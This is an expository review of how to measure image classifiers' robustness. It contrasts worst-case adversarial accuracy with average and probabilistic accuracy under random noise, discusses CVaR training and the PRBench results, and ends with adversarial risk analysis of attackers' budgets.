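| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.128 |
| 1% | 0.233 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 |
| 1 in a million | 0.475 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.600 |

A classifier that misclassified one in a million noisy copies of each picture would have an average accuracy of 99.9999%. Its worst-case accuracy at the customary L2 budget of 0.5 would be zero, because every picture would be within 0.475 of a decision boundary. To pass the worst-case test at that budget, it would have to misclassify fewer than about three in ten million noisy copies of a picture.

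Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers’ robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already proved that for linear classifiers the gap grows with the square root of the dimension. They compared the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer with the largest length at which at most a share q of random perturbations change it. For q below 1/12, the ratio of the random length to the adversarial one is at least

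√d / √(2 ln(2/q))

and at most 1 / √(1 − (12q)^(1/d)). For a CIFAR-10 picture and q = 1%, these bounds are about 17 and 38, and the ratio of 24 for Gaussian noise lies between them.

Their example is a classifier that distinguishes pictures of a vertical line from pictures of a horizontal line. The pictures with vertical lines are slightly brighter all over, and those with horizontal lines are slightly darker. A linear classifier can label every picture correctly by adding up the brightness of the pixels. In a picture of 50 by 50 pixels, the added or subtracted brightness is only 0.002 per pixel, so an attacker can change the answer by shifting every pixel by 0.002, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1. Random perturbations 15 times as large change the answer at most 1% of the time, because their increases and decreases in brightness mostly cancel out.

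Ford and colleagues found that assuming a flat boundary predicts the distance to a neural network's nearest error fairly well, even though the network's actual boundary is curved. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they looked for the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the flat-boundary prediction, −σ · Φ⁻¹(0.01). The largest departure was in an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

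However, the formula gives no guarantee for a single picture. On one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack, which could target any wrong label, found an error at 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that no boundary keeps errors farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat boundary with the same error rate. So if a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.233 of an error, whatever shape the boundary has.

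Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can rank classifiers in opposite orders, because the distance from a picture to the nearest error depends on the shape of the error region. Suppose one classifier has a flat boundary 0.233 away from every picture, and another has a tiny pocket of errors 0.1 away from every picture, which noise hits once in a million draws. The second has the higher average accuracy (99.9999% against 99%), but at a perturbation budget of 0.15 its worst-case accuracy is zero, while the first classifier's is 100%.

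### The gap in tests and the choice of noise

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy under both random perturbations and attack on the same networks. One was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with standard training on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they drew 100 random perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 0.03 (their rounding of 8/255). The network classified 97.64% of the perturbed images correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%.

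Dimension can also explain a gap of this size under L∞. With a linear classifier that has d inputs and weights of equal magnitude, an attacker with radius ε shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction, and the effects add up. Uniform noise shifts each input by a random amount with a standard deviation of ε/√3, and most of the effects cancel. The attacker therefore changes the classifier's score by √(3d) times the standard deviation of the change from noise, which is 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072). The ratio is smaller when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

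At larger radii, random noise also causes many errors, and how many depends heavily on the type of noise. The table gives the same network's average accuracy.

| Radius | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97.64% | 96.16% |
| 0.08 | 76.19% | 61.88% |
| 0.10 | 61.65% | 44.20% |
| 0.12 | 47.07% | 30.60% |

Laplace noise, which produces more very small and very large changes than Gaussian noise, gave results within a point of the Gaussian column. A viability threshold can also be applied to these averages. With τ = 0.70 and linear interpolation between the measured points, the network is viable up to a radius of about 0.089 under uniform noise but only 0.068 under Gaussian noise.

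Part of the difference may come from the strength of the noise, because a radius limits the largest change but does not determine the typical one. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.12 has a standard deviation of 0.069 per value. Noise that moved each value by the full 0.12, up or down at random, would have the same radius but an L2 norm 1.7 times as large. An evaluator who reports average accuracy should therefore give the full noise distribution, including its standard deviation.

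The figures for random noise also leave out the pictures that the network misclassifies without noise. Its clean accuracy is 94.85%, so its average accuracy over all test pictures at a radius of 0.03 is about 0.9764 × 0.9485, or 92.6%, if noise seldom corrects a wrong answer. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scores higher at the same radius, at 99.63%, but its clean accuracy is 83.83%, so it scores lower over all pictures, at about 83.5%. At a radius of 0.12, it leads on both measures, with about 80% against 45% over all pictures.

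### Estimating rare errors

If a classifier errs on 1% of the perturbations of a picture, 100 random draws will include no error 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Even if all 100 answers are correct, an error rate of up to about 3% remains plausible for that picture. This uncertainty hardly affects an average over the whole test set. Zhang and colleagues made nearly 950,000 draws over about 9,500 pictures, so chance in the draws moves their average by much less than 0.1 percentage points.

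If the error rate is p, an evaluator needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. This is 300 draws when p is 1% and three million when p is one in a million. Measuring p accurately takes many more.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed to estimate the probability of a rare error. It uses adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Each perturbation's score is the network's highest output for a wrong class minus its output for the correct class, and the network errs when the score reaches zero.

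The method starts with, say, 10,000 random perturbations, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, and takes the lowest score among those as the first level. It then copies the kept perturbations until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level. These steps spread the copies out into a fresh random sample of the perturbations above that level. The next round keeps the top 10% of this sample and sets a higher level, and the rounds continue until the level reaches zero.

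The estimated error rate is the product of the shares kept in each round. If six rounds keep 10% each and 40% of the perturbations in the seventh are errors, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million. Each tenfold drop in the error rate adds about one round, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many draws.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties the network should satisfy, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them have violations. Plain sampling, with ten billion draws per property, missed the violations of eight of these. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328. On a much larger network for CIFAR-100, a set of images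 in 100 classes, the splitting estimates agreed with plain sampling where errors were common enough to compare the two.

An estimate above zero comes with a misclassified input that the evaluator can inspect. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence, because the method stops once the running product falls below a chosen minimum. The estimate can also be biased if the copies don't take enough steps to spread out, and CIFAR-10 images needed more steps than the smaller MNIST ones. Webb and colleagues added that against an effective attacker, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are.

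In thousands of dimensions, most random steps hardly change the score, just as most noise hardly moves a picture towards the boundary. Webb and colleagues suggested using the gradient to choose better steps. Tit, Furon and Rousset's *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) presented an estimator that uses gradients, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as more efficient. This estimator needs access to the inside of the network, whereas Webb and colleagues' method needs only the network's outputs.

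## Correctness on most perturbations of each input

Average accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed across inputs. Suppose two classifiers are both right on 95% of randomly perturbed pictures. The first is wrong on 5% of the perturbations of every picture. The second is right on every perturbation of 95% of the pictures and wrong on every perturbation of the other 5%. This difference would matter a lot to someone who needs dependable answers about a particular picture.

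Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a measure that separates such cases. The evaluator chooses a tolerance ρ, and an input counts only if the classifier is right on at least a share 1 − ρ of its random perturbations. ProbAcc(ρ) is the share of inputs that pass:

ProbAcc(ρ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ Pr{ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ } ≥ 1 − ρ ], with δ drawn from P

At ρ = 0.01, the first classifier scores 0% and the second scores 95%. At ρ = 0.05, the first scores 100% and the second still scores 95%, so their order reverses.

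On the three invented pictures with ten perturbations each, the classifier is right on 10, 6 and 9 of the perturbations at size 0.2, so its worst-case accuracy is 33%, its ProbAcc(0.1) is 67% and its average accuracy is 83%. At size 0.1 the same three measures are 67%, 100% and 97%. ProbAcc can exceed average accuracy, as it does at size 0.1, because it counts a picture as fully correct when the share of errors is within the tolerance.

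A high ProbAcc guarantees a high average accuracy. If 90% of inputs pass at ρ = 0.01, average accuracy is at least 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%. The reverse guarantee is much weaker. If every input has an error rate of 1.1%, average accuracy is 98.9% but ProbAcc(0.01) is zero.

### How ρ differs from the viability threshold

The tolerance ρ and the viability threshold τ both turn a percentage into a pass or a fail. The threshold sets what share of the test set the classifier must get right at a given perturbation size, while the tolerance sets what share of a single input's perturbations it must get right.

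A user can set both the tolerance ρ and the threshold τ. For a factory camera that sees each part under slightly different light every time, ρ limits how often the camera may misread a given part, and τ is the share of parts that must meet that limit. For the three pictures with ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.70, the classifier is viable at size 0.1, where its ProbAcc is 100%, but not at size 0.2, where it is 67%. It would not be viable at either size by worst-case accuracy.

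Like τ, the tolerance ρ is a hard cutoff. At ρ = 0.01, a picture with an error rate of 1.1% counts the same as one the classifier always gets wrong. Chance also matters more near the cutoff. With 100 draws per picture, a picture with a true error rate of 2% still passes about 40% of the time.

For a flat decision boundary, ProbAcc equals worst-case accuracy at a much smaller radius. Suppose the perturbations are uniform over an L2 ball of radius ε, and let v be the distance from the ball's center at which a flat boundary cuts off a share ρ of the ball. A correctly classified input passes if the boundary is at least v away. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, v is about 0.042ε when ρ = 0.01, so ProbAcc(0.01) at radius ε is approximately the worst-case accuracy a(0.042ε).

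If S and R were CIFAR-10 classifiers with flat boundaries, their ProbAcc(0.01) at a radius of 0.5 would be 91% and 79%, compared with worst-case accuracies of 0% and 60%. S would have the higher ProbAcc(0.01) up to a radius of about 2.4, whereas it has the higher worst-case accuracy only up to 0.1. R would still have the wider viable range at τ = 0.70 and the higher EVP, because replacing worst-case accuracy with ProbAcc(0.01) stretches both curves along the radius axis by the same factor of about 24.

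### Why the cost in accuracy vanishes in high dimensions

Making a model robust to worst-case perturbations usually lowers its ordinary accuracy. Robey and colleagues proved that, in one simple setting, making it correct on most perturbations reduces that accuracy by almost nothing if the inputs have many dimensions.

The theorem assumes two classes of points in d dimensions, normally distributed around μ and −μ with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classifier must be linear, and the perturbations are uniform over an L2 ball whose radius ε is smaller than the length of μ. The theorem compares the smallest achievable share of inputs that fail the ProbAcc test with the lowest ordinary error rate any classifier could have. For any fixed ρ with 0 < ρ ≤ 1/2, the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d as d grows. At ρ = 0, where the classifier has to be right under essentially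 every perturbation, the gap doesn't shrink.

For example, if the classes are equally common, μ has length 2, and ε is 1, the best classifier has an ordinary error rate of 2.3%. The table gives the share of inputs that fail in this case, calculated from the geometry of the ball.

| Dimensions | Distance v needed at ρ = 0.01 | Fail at ρ = 0.01 | Fail at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 8.6% | 15.9% |
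| 100 | 0.23 | 3.8% | 15.9% |
| 3,072 | 0.04 | 2.5% | 15.9% |

The penalty disappears in higher dimensions because the requirement gets easier to meet. To pass, an input must be at least 0.63 from the boundary in ten dimensions but only 0.04 in 3,072. Even with a tolerance of one in a million, the required distance in 3,072 dimensions would be 0.086, and 2.8% of inputs would fail.

When the classes are equally common, the same linear classifier is best by all three standards, so choosing any of them doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. There is a trade-off when one class is more common. The most accurate boundary is then shifted somewhat towards the centre of the rarer class. With the same μ and ε, the worst-case standard doubles this shift, which lowers ordinary accuracy, while the standard of ρ = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions increases it by about 2%.

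For any ρ₀ below one half, Robey and colleagues also constructed a family of classifiers in which worst-case learning needs a number of training examples that grows with log₂(1/ρ₀), while learning with a tolerance of ρ₀ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. The family depends on ρ₀, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Neither theorem covers neural networks trained on photographs, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

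### Conditional value-at-risk

ProbAcc is hard to maximise directly in training. Each input scores either 0 or 1, so a small change to the network usually leaves the score unchanged and there is no gradient to follow. Robey and colleagues instead trained on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a smoother quantity from finance. For a classifier, CVaR is the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ of an input's perturbations.

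Suppose ten random perturbations of one picture have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0. The mean loss is 0.54 and the largest is 3.0. With ρ = 0.2, CVaR is the mean of the two largest losses, which is 2.0. The loss to minimize would be the 3.0 in adversarial training and the 0.54 in training on random noise.

The direct analogue of ProbAcc is value-at-risk, a term from finance for the smallest loss that at most a share ρ of the perturbations exceed. Here it is 0.4. If the largest loss rose from 3.0 to 9.0, value-at-risk would stay at 0.4 but CVaR would rise to 5.0, because CVaR depends on the size of the losses above value-at-risk. CVaR is never lower than value-at-risk, so a network with a low CVaR also has a low value-at-risk.

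CVaR is practical because it is the minimum of a simple expression:

CVaR = min over α of { α + (1/ρ) · E[ max(L − α, 0) ] }

where L is the loss under a random perturbation. In the example, α = 0.4 gives 0.4 + 0.32 / 0.2 = 2.0. The training algorithm draws random perturbations of each picture and adjusts α in a few small steps. It then changes the network to reduce only the losses above α. It never has to search for the worst perturbation.

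### The first results

Robey and colleagues tested their method, probabilistically robust learning, against nine others on CIFAR-10, using perturbations drawn uniformly within an L∞ radius of 8/255. The table shows five of the ten networks. DALE is a variant of adversarial training from the same group.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average under noise | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
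| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 84.69% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method kept nearly all of the standard network's clean accuracy and had the highest ProbAcc, but it gave no protection against an attacker. With adversarial training, ProbAcc(0.01) was only about two points below clean accuracy, compared with fifteen points for standard training, but clean accuracy was ten points lower than with standard training. The paper reports that the new method leads every other method in ProbAcc by more than six points, but its table shows a lead of 5.65 points over DALE.

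The lead was smaller on the other two datasets. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the new method scored 91.74%, compared with 89.92% for training on random noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it scored 98.54%, compared with 98.34% for PGD training, but PGD training kept 94.45% accuracy under attack and the new method kept only 26.03%. When adversarial training barely lowers clean accuracy, as on MNIST, there is little reason to prefer another method.

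### PRBench and the opposite ranking

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In PRBench, their benchmark of 229 networks trained on seven datasets, adversarial training in most cases gave better results than methods designed for random perturbations, even when the test used random perturbations. They concluded that adversarial training also provides robustness to noise, and suggested that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

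For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ProbAcc(0.01) at a radius of 0.03 was 98.01% after PGD training, 94.90% after training on uniform noise and 92.56% after CVaR training. The CVaR network had 33.45% accuracy under twenty rounds of PGD but zero under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking.

Much of the conflict comes from different denominators. Robey and colleagues' formula divides by all test inputs, whereas PRBench's ProbAcc, like its average accuracy, excludes pictures that a network misclassifies without noise. The program that labels every picture "cat" would have a ProbAcc of 100%, because its correct answers never change.

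Zhang and colleagues regard the other choice as a possible inconsistency in Robey and colleagues' code. They argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer under perturbation isn't meaningfully robust. That is true, but ProbAcc requires the correct label, so it already gives no credit for a consistently wrong answer. They also quote another paper's view that a misclassified input should have zero robustness. Scoring the input as zero would keep it in the denominator, whereas PRBench removes it.

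PRBench isn't consistent on this point either. It reports accuracy under attack as a share of all test pictures. It also reports how much better each network does on its training pictures than on its test pictures. For the PGD-trained network, average accuracy at a radius of 0.03 is 99.63% on the test pictures, and the reported gap is 11.4 points. Adding the two would give an impossible training accuracy of 111%, so the gap must have a different denominator, probably all pictures.

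### The ranking over all pictures

PRBench's figures exclude pictures that the network misclassifies unaltered, so multiplying the figures by clean accuracy makes them apply to all test pictures. For ProbAcc, the result is the share of all test pictures that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and on at least 99% of their perturbations. The "all pictures" columns in this table show these products, calculated from the published values for the ResNet-18.

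| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01) at 0.03, published | All pictures | Average at 0.12, published | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 68.27% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 94.85% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% | 94.72% | 82.9% |
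| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 95.46% | 82.4% |

Zhang and colleagues introduced KL-PGD, a variant that looks for perturbations that change the network's output as much as possible, instead of those that raise the loss on the correct label. AT-PR, an earlier hybrid, finds several adversarial perturbations and trains on the one with the largest region of errors around it.

At the small radius, the ranking of the main methods reverses, with noise training best and PGD training last, behind even standard training. At the large radius, adversarial training still leads. PGD training overtakes uniform-noise training at a radius of about 0.09. It scores 82.1% against uniform-noise training's 85.6% at 0.08, and 81.0% against 77.5% at 0.10. A user who expects noise of about the size used in training would choose noise training, while one who expects noise several times larger would have a reason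 to choose adversarial training even if nobody attacks the system.

That second choice depends on the noise and the network. A ResNet-18 trained on Gaussian noise gets 79.6% of all pictures right under uniform noise at 0.12, level with PGD training. Under Gaussian noise at the same radius, it gets 65.8% right, compared with 76.7% for PGD training. Zhang and colleagues also tested five transformers, a newer type of network, pretrained on other pictures. On the same calculation, uniform-noise training beats PGD training on four of the five at 0.12.

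Correcting for the denominator removes only part of the disagreement between the two studies. They now agree closely on PGD training, at 82.2% in PRBench and 82.32% in Robey and colleagues' test, but still differ on CVaR training (83.2% against 88.55%), standard training (85.2% against 79.17%) and noise training (89.4% against 79.19%). Noise training improved ProbAcc over standard training by about four points in PRBench and by almost nothing in Robey and colleagues' test. The CVaR networks' clean accuracies differ by four points, so the networks are almost certainly not equivalent, and differences in training probably account for part of the remaining disagreement.

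The case for CVaR training is weaker than it looked in 2022. In PRBench, plain noise training did better than CVaR training in every column of the table, and it took 3 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 61 for CVaR. PGD training, a form of adversarial training, took 30 seconds, although Robey and colleagues had presented their CVaR method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training.

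### Inputs that fail only when unperturbed

ProbAcc, as originally defined, depends only on the perturbed versions of an input, so a classifier can misclassify the input itself and still pass if it classifies most nearby points correctly.

*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) studies this geometrically. One of its examples has two inputs, one from each class, and a classifier that is right everywhere near them except exactly at one of the inputs. A random perturbation has zero probability of landing on that point, so the original measure counts no errors at any tolerance, although the classifier is wrong on half of the unaltered data.

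Real networks show a milder effect. In Robey and colleagues' SVHN results, a network trained with a one-step version of PGD is right on 80.69% of unaltered pictures and 85.55% of randomly perturbed ones. It must therefore be right on many perturbed versions of the pictures it misclassifies when unaltered, since these account for at least the extra 4.86 percentage points.

Bungert and colleagues repaired the definition by requiring the classifier to be right on the input itself as well as on most of its perturbations. The share of inputs that fail is then a sum of two parts:

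share that fail = ordinary error rate + share classified correctly but with more than ρ of perturbations wrong

They show that the second part behaves like the length of the decision boundary, weighted by how many inputs lie near it. Training with the repaired measure amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on boundaries close to the data.

Multiplying by clean accuracy gave this same quantity, so PRBench's results fit the formula directly. With noise training, 5.8% of pictures are ordinary errors and another 4.8% are correct but fragile. With PGD adversarial training, the figures are 16.2% and 1.7%, so there are about a third as many fragile pictures but nearly three times as many ordinary errors. PRBench's own score reflects only the share of correctly classified pictures that are fragile.

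The repair also affects what ρ means. Robey and colleagues presented ρ as a way to adjust the balance between worst-case and ordinary performance. Bungert and colleagues examined a version with the CVaR penalty, in which the penalty for an input with error rate t is min(t/ρ, 1) instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at ρ. When ρ is 1%, an error rate of 0.5% gives a penalty of one half, and any rate above 1% gives the full penalty. With the repair, the best achievable score approaches that of adversarial training as ρ goes to zero, and that of ordinary training as ρ grows without limit. Without the repair, no value of ρ gives ordinary training, because the measure doesn't include the unaltered input.

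Those limits allow any classifier, including those with boundaries too complex for a network to learn. For a finite network, a small ρ does not guarantee any resistance to attack, as the 0.71% in the CIFAR-10 results shows.

### Trading resistance to attack for accuracy under noise

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir tried to improve on adversarial training for random perturbations. Their method makes each training example by starting from a random image and moving it in a hundred small steps towards both the original image and a higher loss. It then gives less weight to examples with very high losses, so that rare extremes don't dominate training. Zhao and Khastgir also worked on PRBench.

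On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, average accuracy under noise at a scale of 0.2 rose from 77.03% with PGD training to 80.62%, while accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, the average rose from 58.99% to 67.12% and accuracy under attack fell from 24.04% to 17.26%. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either case. A developer who accepts less protection against attackers can therefore get more robustness to noise than adversarial training provides as a side effect.

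These averages also seem to leave out pictures that the network misclassifies without noise, since one network has a clean accuracy of 82.44% but an average of 95.53% at a scale of 0.1. If the averages are multiplied by clean accuracy, the new method still ranks first at 0.2 on both datasets and both network designs, while clean logit pairing ranks first at 0.1 in all four cases. Clean logit pairing is an older form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and the attacked picture.

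The theory behind the method is based on an inequality between error rate and loss. When a network errs, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2. The share of random perturbations that cause errors is therefore at most the mean loss under noise divided by ln 2 (0.693). For example, a mean loss of 0.01 guarantees an error rate of at most about 1.4%. Ordinary noise training lowers this mean loss, and Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that their method follows the same gradient when it uses full weights and enough examples of each picture.

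The experiments used much weaker weights, because the full ones would have shifted nearly all the training onto the easiest images. Each example's weight was proportional to exp(−0.001 × loss), so examples with losses of 0.1 and 5.1 differed in weight by only 0.5%. Removing the weights reduced the CIFAR-100 result from 67.12% to 63.98% on the larger network but made almost no difference on the ResNet-18 (59.78% against 59.83%). The three-point drop may be chance variation between training runs, since the weights differed so little and only one value was reported per network. Most of the larger network's gain over PGD training remains without the weights, so it probably comes from how the method generates its examples.

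The comparison includes no network trained on plain noise, the method that did best at the small radius once PRBench's misclassified pictures were added back. It also reports only averages. A few more correct answers on already fragile pictures could raise an average without changing ProbAcc(0.01).

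## What expected functionality assumes about attackers and users

Expected functionality is a weighted average, so someone has to supply the weights. For a camera that works in fog, weather records can do this. Records are a poor guide to future attacks, because attackers look for whatever the current classifier gets wrong. The security objection to expected functionality builds on this difference:

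1. Attackers choose their perturbations.
2. They choose them to suit the classifier, so the perturbations have no fixed probability distribution.
3. Without a fixed distribution, an expected value doesn't predict how the classifier will perform under attack.

If all three premises hold, an expected value doesn't measure security.

### Whether attacks have a distribution

The second premise depends on who moves first, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). If attackers settle on a method that doesn't depend on the classifier, the defender can collect samples of the perturbed inputs it produces and train a new classifier on them. But if the defender has to commit first, attackers can build perturbations from the finished classifier's parameters, and the defender has no static distribution to learn from. Carlini and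 Wagner broke many early defences that tried to detect adversarial examples by their statistical traces. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules about who moves first might have avoided this cycle of defences being proposed and broken.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) simulated a spammer who tries to evade a spam filter by adding one word to each message, chosen because it is common in legitimate email but not in spam. The share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. Past email shows how often spam contains that word, but that frequency is out of date as soon as spammers learn that the filter relies on the word.

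Risk analysts have had the same dispute about terrorism. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security produced a computer model of the risk from 28 biological agents, using experts' estimates of the probabilities of terrorists' decisions. The US National Research Council (2008) reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Its committee accepted random variables for modelling natural disasters but objected to representing terrorists with them alone, because terrorists watch the country's defences and adjust their tactics. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised against basing decisions on the model until the department had corrected it.

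The committee considered probability well suited to the task, but objected to probabilities that experts assign without working out what the adversary would want to do. The equal weights that McCoppin and colleagues recommend for EVP are open to the same criticism.

### The attacker also chooses the size

This objection applies less to EVP than to average accuracy under random perturbation, because EVP uses worst-case accuracy within each perturbation size. But an attacker also chooses the size, and one who can use a perturbation of 0.25 has no reason to stop at 0.05. At τ = 0.70, all of S's EVP of 0.109 comes from sizes below about 0.13. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.25, S's accuracy is 47.5% and its functionality is zero.

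The weights therefore make sense only if they represent uncertainty about what limits the attacker, which may be the resources a large perturbation takes or the need to hide it. In the simplest case, the limit is the same for every classifier. Suppose an attacker gains g from each error and loses k · ε by making a perturbation of size ε. If the attacker can choose a different size for each input, perturbing input x is worthwhile only when k · r(x) is less than g. The classifier stays right on the inputs whose distance r(x) is greater than g/k, so its accuracy is a(g/k), and g/k acts as the attacker's budget. A defender who doesn't know this ratio can assign probabilities to its possible values and use them as p(ε) in the general formula for expected functionality.

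For example, some attackers might have a budget of 0.05 and the rest a budget of 0.25. At τ = 0.70, S's functionality is 0.855 against the weaker attackers and zero against the stronger ones, while R's is 0.78 and 0.70. S has the higher expected functionality only if more than about 90% of attackers are weak. Using EVP's equal weights instead amounts to assuming that a budget between 0 and 0.05 is as likely as one between 0.20 and 0.25.

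When the limit is the need to hide, the best size can depend on the classifier. Consider an attacker who has to use one size for all inputs and wants as many unnoticed errors as possible. If the chance of going unnoticed falls steadily from 100% at size 0 to zero at size 0.5, the attacker maximises

(1 − 2ε) · (1 − a(ε))

Against S, the attacker's best perturbation size is about 0.24, where half the answers are wrong and 53% of the perturbations go unnoticed. Against R, the best size is zero, because R already gets 20% of unaltered inputs wrong and perturbing inputs would lose the attacker more errors to detection than it would add. Since the best size depends on the classifier, no single distribution of sizes is right for both.

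### Working out what attackers will do

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for deriving such distributions. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with two people, Daphne and Apollo, who submit sealed bids for a rare book. Daphne doesn't know what the book is worth to Apollo, so she puts a probability distribution on its value to him. She works out what he would bid at each value, which gives her a distribution of his bids. She then chooses the bid that maximises her expected profit.

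Rios Insua and colleagues apply the method to machine learning. A defender who is considering defence d estimates p(a | d), the probability of attack a once attackers have seen d. A computer draws many possible attackers from the defender's beliefs about their goals and knowledge, finds each one's best attack on d, and counts how often each attack comes up. The defender then chooses the d with the highest value of

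Σₐ u(d, a) · p(a | d)

where u(d, a) is the value to the defender of the result. This satisfies the National Research Council's demand, because the probabilities of attacks are now an output. In EVP, by contrast, p(ε) is the same for every classifier.

Banks and colleagues argue that standard game theory leads to pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes the most damaging attack possible, when opponents are often less ruthless and calculating. They also admit that every version of their own method takes significant effort. To predict an attacker who doesn't see the defence in advance, the defender may have to estimate what the attacker believes about the defender, and so on through further levels of belief.

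The estimates can also be wrong. Rios Insua and colleagues say that attackers almost never know everything about a system, except perhaps insiders, whereas Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume they do. If attackers know more than the defender assumed, the estimate of expected functionality will be too high. Worst-case accuracy at a given budget doesn't depend on a guess about the attacker's knowledge, which is a strong reason to report it for any system someone has a motive to attack.

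Some attackers face no practical limit on how much they can change an input. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. In one of their cases, a person illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will put up with obvious cropping or a recording of a television screen. Subtle changes can help an attacker avoid detection for longer, but an attacker who can't succeed with a subtle change may make a larger one.

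EVP omits the factor 1/M, so it doesn't show how badly classifiers do against such attackers. If budgets were spread evenly between 0 and 10, expected functionality at τ = 0.70 would be 0.011 for S and 0.019 for R, so both would be nearly useless.

### The case against a fixed budget

Worst-case accuracy at a fixed budget also depends on choices that are hard to justify. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a threat model as a function that measures perturbations and a threshold for how large they may be. The most common combination is a norm and a customary ε, but others are possible.

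Norms are also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is to people. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but usually a large one in any of these norms. In an extreme case, a CIFAR-10-sized picture of black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, the shift swaps black and white in nearly every pixel. The change has an L2 norm of about 55, which is 110 times the customary budget of 0.5. Raising the budget to include such shifts would also admit many changes that anyone would notice.

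*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on its authors' security evaluations of deployed systems, also finds it unclear how this threat model applies to systems in use. It reports that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign is easier than the often-cited attack of putting stickers on it to fool a self-driving car, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, so they doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

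Even researchers who train models against worst-case attacks worry about relying on a single perturbation budget. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) discusses the common concern that accuracy may drop sharply if the attacker's budget is slightly larger than the one used in training. Its training method starts with a small budget for each input and multiplies it by a fixed factor until the attack succeeds or the budget reaches a maximum. Inputs that are easy to attack therefore get smaller perturbations than those that are harder to attack.

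Critics also argue that the worst case is too cautious a measure when nobody is attacking. Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training treats all perturbations alike and so overcompensates for rare ones. Arcaini and colleagues note that attackers construct adversarial examples from a network's internal structure, whereas the image errors caused by a damaged microscope sensor don't depend on that structure. A hospital worried about overexposed images learns more by testing the network on those images than on adversarial examples. The hospital can also measure how often natural perturbations occur, so the objection to expected values doesn't apply to them.

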